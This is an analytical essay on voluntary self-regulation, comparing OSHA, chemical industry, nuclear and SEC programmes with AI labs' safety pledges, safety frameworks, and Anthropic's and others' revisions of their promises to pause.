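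The programme was also becoming harder to supervise. Insurance Journal's *OSHA Voluntary Workplace Safety Program Needs Oversight, Says Study* (2009) reports that workplaces with fewer than 100 workers made up 28% of participating sites in 2003 and 39% in 2008. OSHA needs to check each site separately, so smaller sites require more checks per thousand workers. Two months after the audit, Jordan Barab, the acting head of OSHA, used *Improving Administration of the Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009) to order its regional offices to make changes.

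OSHA did fewer routine inspections, but it did too little to check whether the exempt workplaces still deserved their exemption. AI labs change faster than most workplaces, so a regulator that trusted a lab because of its conduct with one model would have even more reason to check again before the next one.

### Chemical companies that graded themselves

According to Nash, trade associations have adopted environmental codes only in industries that the public and government see as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control. The American chemical industry had that reputation in the 1980s. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the industry, down from 30% ten years earlier, and most of them didn't distinguish one chemical company from another.

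In October 1989 the chemical industry's main trade association created Responsible Care and made it compulsory for members. Some people thought the companies wanted to head off "an avalanche of regulation", as Basta puts it in the trade magazine Chemical Processing. Members promised to follow ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices. Unlike OSHA, the EPA didn't offer them an exemption from inspections in return, so Responsible Care is mainly a test of whether such promises improve conduct.

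Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The codes required companies to take certain actions but set no targets for the results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. The association could expel members but never expelled one for failing to meet the requirements. One of its board members described this approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust rules often limit how far an industry can punish its own members, and they may also limit agreements between AI labs.

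King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme worked. They used the toxic emissions reports that factories were legally required to file, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each facility's emissions from its size and type of business, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

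Large and well-known companies were more likely to be members, which makes sense because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Companies that polluted more than similar businesses were also more likely to be members, which is the opposite of the selection problem in the factory example above. A programme that requires little and offers protection from criticism may attract the companies that most need protection.

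Members didn't improve faster than non-members. In one analysis they improved more slowly, but the gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. The evidence that the programme failed to help is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did harm. The industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, but its progress sped up after 1990 because non-members improved faster, while members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have done more to improve non-members than members, by making outsiders pay more attention to non-members.

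Membership in an industry code has been called a "smoke screen" when no one checks compliance, because careless companies look like careful ones once they have all adopted the same code. Without a common code, each company would respond to public pressure in its own way, and outsiders could learn something from the differences. If AI labs' safety frameworks become more alike without anyone checking them, regulators may find it harder to tell which labs are careful.

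Members may have reported their emissions more accurately than non-members, which would have made them look dirtier by comparison in King and Lenox's study. The codes also covered accidents and workers' safety, which King and Lenox didn't measure.

By 2002 the industry had made the programme stricter, replacing the original codes with a new management system and adding a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Andrew King has since written, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, that a federal report credited the research with directly helping to improve the programme. The lack of results became visible partly because the law already required chemical companies to publish their emissions. King and Lenox thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible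 in many other industries.

### Nuclear operators with a regulator behind them

American nuclear companies also faced a crisis of public trust after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. Later that year they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects its members' plants. Its teams include staff from other nuclear companies, who know what a well-run plant looks like. Chief executives hear how their plants compare with others, so a badly run plant embarrasses its owner in front of other chief executives.

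If embarrassment isn't enough, INPO can turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shared its assessments with the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Joseph Rees, who studied INPO in detail for a 1994 book, described the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" and judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

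Rees's judgement is favourable, but it doesn't show that INPO could have done this alone. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so their effects are hard to separate. The NRC kept inspecting reactors and had the power to close a plant throughout. It stepped back in a narrow way in 1985, when it held off writing binding rules on staff training and relied on INPO's accreditation instead, but in 1990 a federal court ruled that Congress had required binding rules.

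The nuclear industry also had advantages that would be hard to reproduce. It had fewer companies than the chemical industry, and government regulation reduced competition between them. A nuclear operator that shut a reactor for repairs lost money but had less reason to fear losing its whole market to a careless rival. A serious accident at any plant could also have turned the public against the whole industry.

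### Investment banks that could leave

By 2004 the largest American investment banks had become global groups, and no American regulator had clear legal authority to supervise each group as a whole. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates brokers and financial markets, offered to do so if the banks volunteered. In return, it let their brokerage businesses use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed to cover losses. According to the Daily Herald, SEC staff inspected five banks under the programme: Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Merrill Lynch, Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns.

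Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008, and the SEC's inspector general published a scathing report on the bank that September. By then Lehman Brothers had gone bankrupt, Merrill Lynch had agreed to sell itself, and the other two banks had moved under Federal Reserve supervision. On 26 September the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the programme.

Cox said in the SEC's announcement that the crisis had made it "abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work". He thought the banks' freedom to leave whenever they liked weakened the programme and made people take the SEC's authority less seriously. He attributed most of the inspector general's criticisms to the SEC's lack of specific legal power to supervise the groups.

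Cox had an obvious reason to blame the programme's design, since the alternative was to blame his own agency. CBS News' *Will There be an SEC Next Year* reports that the inspector general found the SEC had repeatedly missed warning signs at Bear Stearns. American Banker's *SEC Ends Bank Program After Bear Stearns Report* adds that the inspector general criticised how the SEC oversaw the assessment of brokers' risks. Legal power doesn't help inspectors who overlook a problem, and mandatory supervision didn't guarantee safety either. Washington Mutual, which was under federal supervision by law, failed the day before Cox ended the SEC's programme.

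But the freedom to leave could have made the SEC's job harder. An inspector who found a serious problem at a bank might hesitate to demand an expensive fix, because the bank could withdraw and the SEC would then lose both its influence and its access to information.

### The threat behind the promise

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite explain how a regulator can cooperate with companies without giving up its power over them. The regulator starts at the bottom of a pyramid of measures, with advice and persuasion. If a company doesn't cooperate, the regulator moves up to warnings, then fines, then criminal charges, and finally revoking the company's licence. If the company improves, the regulator moves back down. A company that knows the regulator can use the harshest measures has good reason to respond to persuasion, so those measures should rarely be necessary.

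This helps to explain why the promises in the five programmes worked best where the regulator could still see what companies were doing and punish bad conduct.

| Programme | Outside checks after joining | Power behind the promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA Audit Policy | Government inspections, though fewer | Penalties under existing law | Companies improved, perhaps only those with clean records |
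| OSHA's programme | Weak, even after some deaths | OSHA could inspect, fine or remove a site | Some unfit sites stayed in, and OSHA didn't know the effect on injuries |
| Responsible Care, 1990–96 | None required by the programme | Expulsion, which the association never used | Members improved no faster than non-members |
| INPO | Inspections by INPO and the NRC | The NRC could close a plant | Accident risk fell, according to Rees |
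| SEC's bank programme | SEC inspections that missed warning signs | Little specific legal authority, and banks could leave | Bear Stearns collapsed |

Five cases can't prove these conditions are enough, especially as the programmes differed in many other ways. OSHA had the power to act but didn't use it well. King also thinks successful programmes need a way to revise their rules as circumstances change, and that pressure from campaigners can sometimes replace a threat from government.

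The threat of new laws can also persuade companies to make promises in the first place. Toffel and Short cite research suggesting that self-regulation can outperform government regulation when companies take that threat seriously and extra precautions are inexpensive. AI labs may well fear new laws, but a long delay is expensive for a lab in a race. The threat can also fade if the promises reassure voters and officials, as voluntary programmes did in experiments by Malhotra and colleagues. Companies may then have less reason to keep those promises.

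AI labs share some of the conditions that helped INPO. There are only a few frontier labs, their staff understand one another's work, and a disaster at one could damage them all. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could do some of the work of INPO's inspectors. But the labs compete much more fiercely than nuclear operators did, and the federal centre that tests American models before release can't order a lab to hold a model back. Companies can also leave their agreements with the centre at any time, the same weakness Cox complained about in the SEC's programme.

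The EPA also had years of inspection records, which it could compare with companies' promises to decide which ones to believe. Governments have only a few years' experience with frontier labs, and AI has no equivalent of the chemical industry's emissions reports, which give comparable figures from every company every year. Without similar reports, AI labs' promises could fail to improve safety for years before anyone could show it.

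## Have AI labs done what they promised?

The available evidence shows that AI labs have kept some promises and broken others, but it isn't enough for outsiders to judge many of them. Comparable figures aren't available from every lab, so the evidence consists of what the labs publish, what journalists find out and what former employees say.

### Scoring the White House pledges

The most detailed study of compliance, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), scored 16 companies on the eight White House commitments. Fifteen of them signed in 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. The study divided the commitments into 30 smaller ones, using the original wording. The red-teaming commitment, for example, became three questions: whether the company tests its own models, whether it brings in outside experts, and whether the tests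 cover every danger on the White House's list.

For each promise, a company scored one point if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 showed that it had kept the promise, and zero otherwise. News reports, leaks and outside analysis didn't count. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and promise. They agreed on about three-quarters of them, and the whole team settled the rest. Many disagreements arose because the promises were ambiguous.

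The companies averaged about 52%, though different versions of the paper give figures from 52% to 54%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, but it had signed only about five months before the cutoff.

| Commitment | Average score | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% | Companies that make neither often got the points automatically; the eight that do averaged 84% |
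| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 described what their models can do, but only five reported safety tests |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that their trust and safety teams had real authority or resources |
| Sharing information | 53% | All 16 had joined a federal safety consortium, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements giving the government access to their models |
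| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered all the listed dangers |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

The figure for protecting model weights is uncertain, because Wang and colleagues give 17% in their abstract but 23% in their results section. The difference appears to come from Palantir, which is among the 11 companies with a score of zero in the text but has full marks in the detailed table. Either way, this was the companies' worst result. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the promise made little sense for some companies, because those companies mostly don't develop models.

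The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed in September. The July group had slightly longer to act, but both had at least 15 months. Wang and colleagues suspect the commitments were closer to how the July group already did business.

Six of the seven companies in the July group also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, and averaged 74%. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the September average. Signing early therefore seems to matter less than being a large frontier developer with safety staff and documents already in place.

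### What the scores cannot show

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found too little published evidence that a company had kept its promise, not that the company had broken it. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company with excellent security might say little about it to avoid helping thieves, and it would then score the same as a company with no security.

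The opposite problem is that companies get credit for things they would have done anyway. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, but a company has to tell customers what its model can do in order to sell it. Suppose Larkfield was already doing 24 of the 30 things before it signed and did 25 afterwards, while a rival went from 5 to 15. Larkfield would score 83% and the rival 50%, even though the promise changed only one thing at Larkfield and might have changed ten at the rival.

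To measure the effect of the promises, researchers would need to know what each company did before it signed and compare signers with similar companies that never signed. This is difficult because most leading American developers signed within a few months of each other. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a promise, partly to show whether they have changed anything.

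A company can also earn a point with very little effort. In July 2024, a year after the first pledges, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses labs' safety work, thought most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. For example, Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders for finding flaws, but their programmes excluded jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. He said OpenAI's programme excluded all problems with its models. Wang and colleagues, using evidence that runs to five months later, gave OpenAI full marks for the same commitment. OpenAI may have improved its programme in between, or Wang and colleagues may have interpreted the commitment more generously.

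Testing raises the same difficulty. Transformer cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o into one week and planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. If the report is right, OpenAI still did the testing it had promised, as Larkfield did when it spent a weekend on tests that needed a month. Stein-Perlman also said that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, an ability the White House text specifically mentions. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking abilities, which could be a precursor to self-copying.

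Companies sometimes credit themselves with more than outsiders do. Meta says it met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models. Wang and colleagues gave it no credit for that because they counted only information that went beyond what was already public. They were more positive about a page on which Anthropic lists each of its commitments beside what it has done about it. The page doesn't prove that Anthropic has kept every commitment, but critics can use it to find specific claims to check.

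### Who published a safety framework?

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is easier to check, because it had a deadline (the French summit in February 2025) and anyone can see whether a company has published a document.

When the deadline arrived, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, found that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had missed at least one part of the promise. By the end of the year there were twenty signatories, and twelve had published a framework. The other eight are not on METR's list of published frameworks: IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, and the later signatories MiniMax and 01.AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts eight companies that had not kept the promise, including all three Chinese signatories.

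Ten months after the deadline, 60% of the companies had kept a promise that required little more than writing and publishing a document. Most of the others were not leading frontier developers, so the rate is higher among companies building the most dangerous models. All the large American labs had published the document.

A company can also keep its promise to publish a framework without committing to much in it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company that adopted the best practices found among all its peers would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%. The paper also found much of the wording too vague to tell whether a company had kept its commitments.

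### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a new team called Superalignment, which would work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Keeping this promise would require OpenAI to give up more than most promises would, because it needed the same chips to train its models and serve its customers.

OpenAI never came close to giving its Superalignment team the 20% of computing power it had promised, according to about six people familiar with the team who spoke to Fortune (2024). They said the company's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it, when the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. The New Yorker later put the team's share at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's short summary of the magazine's investigation,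 *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

Quartz reported that, according to one source, OpenAI had never made clear whether its promise meant 20% each year for four years or 5% a year. If OpenAI had 100,000 chips throughout, the team would have had 20,000 at a time on the first reading and 5,000 on the second. A share of 1–2% would have given it 1,000 to 2,000, less than either reading required.

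OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz's request for comment. The case against it depends heavily on unnamed sources, some of whom may have been unhappy with the company. But their accounts are consistent, and OpenAI could answer them by publishing its figures. Without their leaks, outsiders could not have known how many chips the team received.

### Google's late safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model, on 25 March 2025. It did not publish a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and limits. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) explained that Google had promised three times to report on its most powerful new models: in the White House pledges, in a voluntary G7 code and in Seoul.

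| Date (2025) | What Google did |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Released the model to the public without a model card |
| 2 April | Told Fortune that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" |
| 16 April | Published a six-page model card that didn't mention outside testing |
| 28 April | Added a mention of outside testers without naming them |
| Late June | Published a longer report |

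In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments and called the delay "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google replied that it was keeping all its public commitments, and that the UK's AI Security Institute and other outsiders had tested the model. But it also told TIME that it had given the institute the model only after releasing it.

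The reporting pledges that Nolan and Kahn quote specify what a report should contain but set no deadline. Google had called the March release experimental and said that a detailed report would come with the final version. Millions of people may use an experimental model, so the label is a poor excuse for leaving them without safety information, but it makes it harder to prove that Google broke the wording of the pledges.

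The case is clearer on outside testing. In Seoul, Google promised to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders take part in assessing its models. Google didn't answer when Fortune asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. PauseAI, the campaign group that published the letter, says that none of the technical reports Google issued between April and June named its outside testers or said whether governments had been involved. The lawmakers asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for its reports and to name its testers. These changes would make it much easier to tell whether Google is keeping its promises.

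Google had scored 86% for public reporting in the study by Wang and colleagues, which used evidence ending less than three months before the release. A good record on earlier models didn't guarantee prompt reporting on the next one.

Other labs have had similar disputes. OpenAI published its safety report on Deep Research, a research tool, weeks after the launch, and critics found Meta's report on Llama 4 short and lacking in detail. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model" because some other OpenAI models performed better. Whether that was consistent with the White House pledge depends on what counts as the frontier. GPT-4.1 almost certainly surpassed the best models of July 2023, when OpenAI signed. But if the frontier moves with every release, OpenAI can sell any model slightly weaker than its best without reporting on it.

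### Stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, requires stricter protections as models become more dangerous. Under the version in force in May 2025, Anthropic had to move a model up to the next level of protection if the model reached a threshold for dangerous capabilities, or if the company hadn't yet established that the model was far enough below one. The relevant threshold concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

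On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with protections it had not required for any earlier model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes them. Filters check what users ask and what the model answers, and block a narrow range of dangerous material. Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security measures to protect the model's weights. For example, two people must approve access to the weights, and limits on outgoing data make it harder to copy such a large file unnoticed.

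Anthropic did what its policy required when it took this step. The policy called for the protections unless the company could rule the danger out, and it had not done so. Anthropic described the step as proactive because it had not determined whether Opus 4 really needed the protections. It kept the right to relax them if later tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

This case is better evidence than the White House scores that a promise affected what a lab did. Anthropic had written down in advance what would trigger the protections. It began preparing them around the launch of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, after concluding that this model didn't need them but that a successor might. When it released Opus 4 with the protections, it also released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the older, weaker standard. A general change in Anthropic's attitude to safety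 can't explain why it applied different standards to two models released together. A careful lab without a policy might still have protected its more capable model better, but it would have had less reason to prepare months ahead.

The promise was also fairly easy to keep. Anthropic was still able to release the model, and it says the filters needed only moderate extra computing power, though they sometimes block harmless questions. The evidence that it complied comes mainly from Anthropic itself, which wrote the policy, tested the model and decided which level applied.

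### Which promises do labs keep?

If labs weigh what they would gain by breaking a promise against the chance of being caught, they should mostly keep promises that are undemanding, specific and easy for the public to check. The record only partly supports this.

| Promise | Cheap? | Specific? | Can the public check? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report what models can do | Yes, and it helps sales | Fairly | Yes | 16 of 16 companies did |
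| Report safety tests | Fairly, but results may embarrass | Fairly | Yes | 5 of 16 did |
| Reward outsiders who find flaws | Fairly | Fairly | Yes | 8 of 16 scored zero |
| Help citizens understand AI | Yes | No | Partly | No company got the point |
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | 12 of 20 had by December 2025 |
| Explain who tested Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | Fairly | Yes | Google gave few details |
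| Give alignment research 20% of computing power | No | Only partly | No | OpenAI didn't, according to Fortune's sources |
| Protect Claude Opus 4 more strictly | Fairly | Yes | Partly | Anthropic did, by its own account |

Cost clearly affects which promises labs keep, but commercial interest seems to matter more. A lab can describe a model's abilities and its safety tests in the same document, with about the same amount of writing for each. All 16 companies described abilities, but only five described safety tests. Abilities attract customers, while safety results may put them off, and some companies may not have run the tests at all. Rewarding outsiders for finding flaws is also cheap for companies of this size, yet half of them got no points for it.

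Specific wording makes a broken promise harder to deny, but it doesn't make companies keep the promise, as the eight missing frameworks show. A company can't plausibly claim to have published a safety framework when it hasn't, whereas Google can still maintain that it kept its vaguer reporting promises.

The White House scores can't show whether labs are more likely to keep promises that the public can check, because labs got no credit for private conduct. Individual cases are more useful. Google published its model card and added a mention of outside testers within five weeks of the release, while journalists and campaigners were complaining in public. Google had already said a report was coming, so the criticism may only have sped it up. OpenAI's research team went without its promised chips for most of a year before the public heard about it.

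These cases are also a biased sample. Journalists write about broken promises more often than kept ones, and no one can write about a breach that stays secret. So the record could make the labs' conduct look worse or better than it was.

Broader assessments from 2026 are mixed too. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) examines the labs' voluntary commitments against six conditions for legitimate authority and rates them as failing on four and strained on two. Its main criticism is that labs judge themselves, though it acknowledges that several have delayed or restricted releases because of their own tests. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) called stated commitments an unreliable proxy for actual safety, citing gaps between what Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI said and what they did. Neither assessment checks the promises one by one,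 as Wang and colleagues did.

The promises AI labs have kept well are the less useful ones to a regulator deciding when to step in. An official can check in minutes whether a lab has published a framework or described a model's abilities, so trusting the lab to do so saves almost no work. Trust would save much more work where the regulator would otherwise have to repeat a lab's tests, inspect its security or order it to hold back a model. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that these promises are under the most pressure, because even a lab that cares about safety needs investors who want a return.

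There is no compliance rate for the Seoul promise to stop. Anthropic did hold back Claude Mythos Preview, but when a lab decides that its model is safely below its risk threshold and releases it, outsiders can't tell whether the lab kept the promise or misjudged the risk.

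## What is a promise worth if the lab can rewrite it?

A lab that finds a safety promise too burdensome can avoid breaking it by publishing a new version of its safety framework that leaves the promise out. All twelve companies in METR's comparison had planned for revisions to their frameworks, and some revision is sensible, because nobody writing rules in 2023 knew what the models of 2026 could do. But suppose a regulator has left Larkfield alone because the lab promised to pause if its safeguards weren't ready. If Larkfield deletes that promise a month before it would have to pause, it will no longer be committed to the pause the regulator was relying on.

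### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The policy set out increasingly strict sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as writing that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures. The promise covered release as well as training. It survived three revisions, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the policy.

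Those revisions changed what would trigger stricter safeguards and how strong the safeguards had to be. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the main changes.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Required a pause if safeguards fell behind |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Replaced fixed tests with a general argument that a model is well below a danger threshold, and allowed longer gaps between full assessments |
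| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes, and dropped a promise to design the tests for each level by the time Anthropic built models at the level below |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrowed the list of thieves that the stricter security standard had to stop |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Replaced the general promise to pause with promises that depend on competitors |

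In May 2025, Anthropic made a small change to its stricter security standard, eight days before applying it for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. The standard already did not require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The change extended that exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees could steal the model anyway. That argument is reasonable, but Anthropic kept its promise to protect Opus 4 more strictly by meeting a standard it had just made easier.

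Version 3.0 went much further. Anthropic now promised to delay only in certain situations, and only for "highly capable" models. It provisionally defined these as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promised in version 3.0 |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
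| Every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case | To delay until its own protections are at least as good |
| A competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A close competitor has such a model and weak protections | No promise to delay |

The old promise would have required a pause in the last situation too, and that is where a lab would find pausing hardest.

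Anthropic kept some fixed commitments. It said it would maintain or improve the protections it had introduced for Opus 4, whatever its rivals did. For more dangerous models, it described the safeguards the whole industry ought to have, but said it couldn't commit to adopting them on its own. It also promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a roadmap of safety goals that it would grade itself against. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July 2026, according to the policy's changelog.

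### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic (2026) explained that its danger thresholds were much vaguer in practice than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but passing didn't prove that they were dangerous. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available before such trials finish. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway, but it thought such uncertain evidence would not persuade governments and other labs to do the same.

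In 2023 Anthropic hoped that by the time its models needed the most demanding safeguards, governments would help provide them. Instead, politicians turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of those safeguards may be beyond any single company. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which called the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible". The company could have defined its future safety levels loosely enough to make compliance easy, but said this would undermine the point of the policy.

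Anthropic's remaining reason was competition. It argued that if one lab paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful labs would set the pace, and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet. It told Business Insider that its decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

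The argument about competition depends on how a rival would respond to a pause. Suppose Larkfield's unready model would add 2 percentage points to the chance of a disaster this year and a careless rival's model would add 6, for a total of 8. If Larkfield pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls to 6. Pausing makes the world less safe only if it raises the rival's contribution above 8, perhaps because the rival gains Larkfield's customers and researchers, or because nobody is left at the frontier to show that better safeguards are practical. This is possible, but it needs evidence, and Anthropic didn't give figures. Any lab can also make this argument by assuming that it is more careful than its rivals.

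Outside reactions were often hostile. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who followed the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some had concluded that no lab's safety commitments were worth anything. An Anthropic insider defended the change in a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The insider pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't follow similar ones, but conceded that readers could easily have thought Anthropic had bound itself.

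Anthropic had reserved the right to revise its policy and announced the change openly, so "broken" may be the wrong word. But many people had relied on a firmer promise than the one it made, and Anthropic dropped the promise just as it could see that keeping it might soon require large sacrifices. This is the time inconsistency problem that Kydland and Prescott described.

Anthropic still acted cautiously after dropping the promise. In April 2026, under the new policy, it held back Claude Mythos Preview. But a regulator deciding whether to intervene needs to know in advance what a lab will do, and a lab's case-by-case judgment is much harder to predict than a standing rule.

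### What the other labs changed

OpenAI had added an exception of its own ten months before Anthropic's version 3.0. The Preparedness Framework it published on 15 April 2025 allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and conclude that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

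The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it may only slow one. Suppose four labs each block 95% of dangerous requests, and then one of them releases a model that blocks 60%. If the other three only have to do better than the worst lab, they could all drop to 61%. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should rule this out, but OpenAI would decide whether it was met. Any lab can also argue that it adds little risk once a worse model is on sale.

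The most thorough comparison of the labs' current frameworks is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). Its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed promises to pause.

| Lab | Latest framework assessed | What the reviewers found | Grade for framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Version 3.2, 29 April 2026 | A promise to pause became a promise to consider it, depending on competitors | B- |
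| OpenAI | Version 2, 15 April 2025 | Requirements can change in response to competitors | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Version 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Earlier promises to pause no longer have any real effect | C |
| Meta | Version 2, 7 April 2026 | Promises to pause are weaker than before | C- |
| xAI | 20 August 2025 | No procedure connects its danger thresholds to release decisions | D |

Google DeepMind also expanded its framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and the use of models inside the company. It added alert thresholds to warn that a model may soon reach a dangerous level. But the reviewers couldn't tell which body inside the company could halt a release without its executives' agreement. Meta published more detail about how its models might cause harm and added the loss of human control to the dangers it considers. But it did not disclose which test results would cross a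 threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and its board has no stated power over releases. Both frameworks now explain more about the dangers but promise less about what the company would do.

One reviewer blamed Anthropic for the wider retreat, saying its decision had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". Anthropic's decision can't explain OpenAI's clause, which came first. The versions of the Google DeepMind and Meta frameworks that the reviewers assessed appeared within two months of Anthropic's change, but labs facing the same competition might have weakened their promises anyway.

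The Future of Life Institute notes that in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But no company promised to pause first. Each wanted several well-funded labs, in both the United States and China, to stop at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. None of the proposals defined what would start or end a pause.

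### How much weight can the Index bear?

Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies for the Index, using 37 indicators in six areas and evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI, and that several of the reviewers are prominent researchers who share its concerns. One of them, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, said that companies were now planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so" (Future of Life Institute). His claim goes further than the text of Anthropic's policy, which leaves such a release possible but contains no plan for one.

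Some of the indicators also reflect the institute's own views. One is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Another is whether the company filled in the institute's survey, which Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't do. A lab could reasonably oppose the prohibition and still test its models very carefully.

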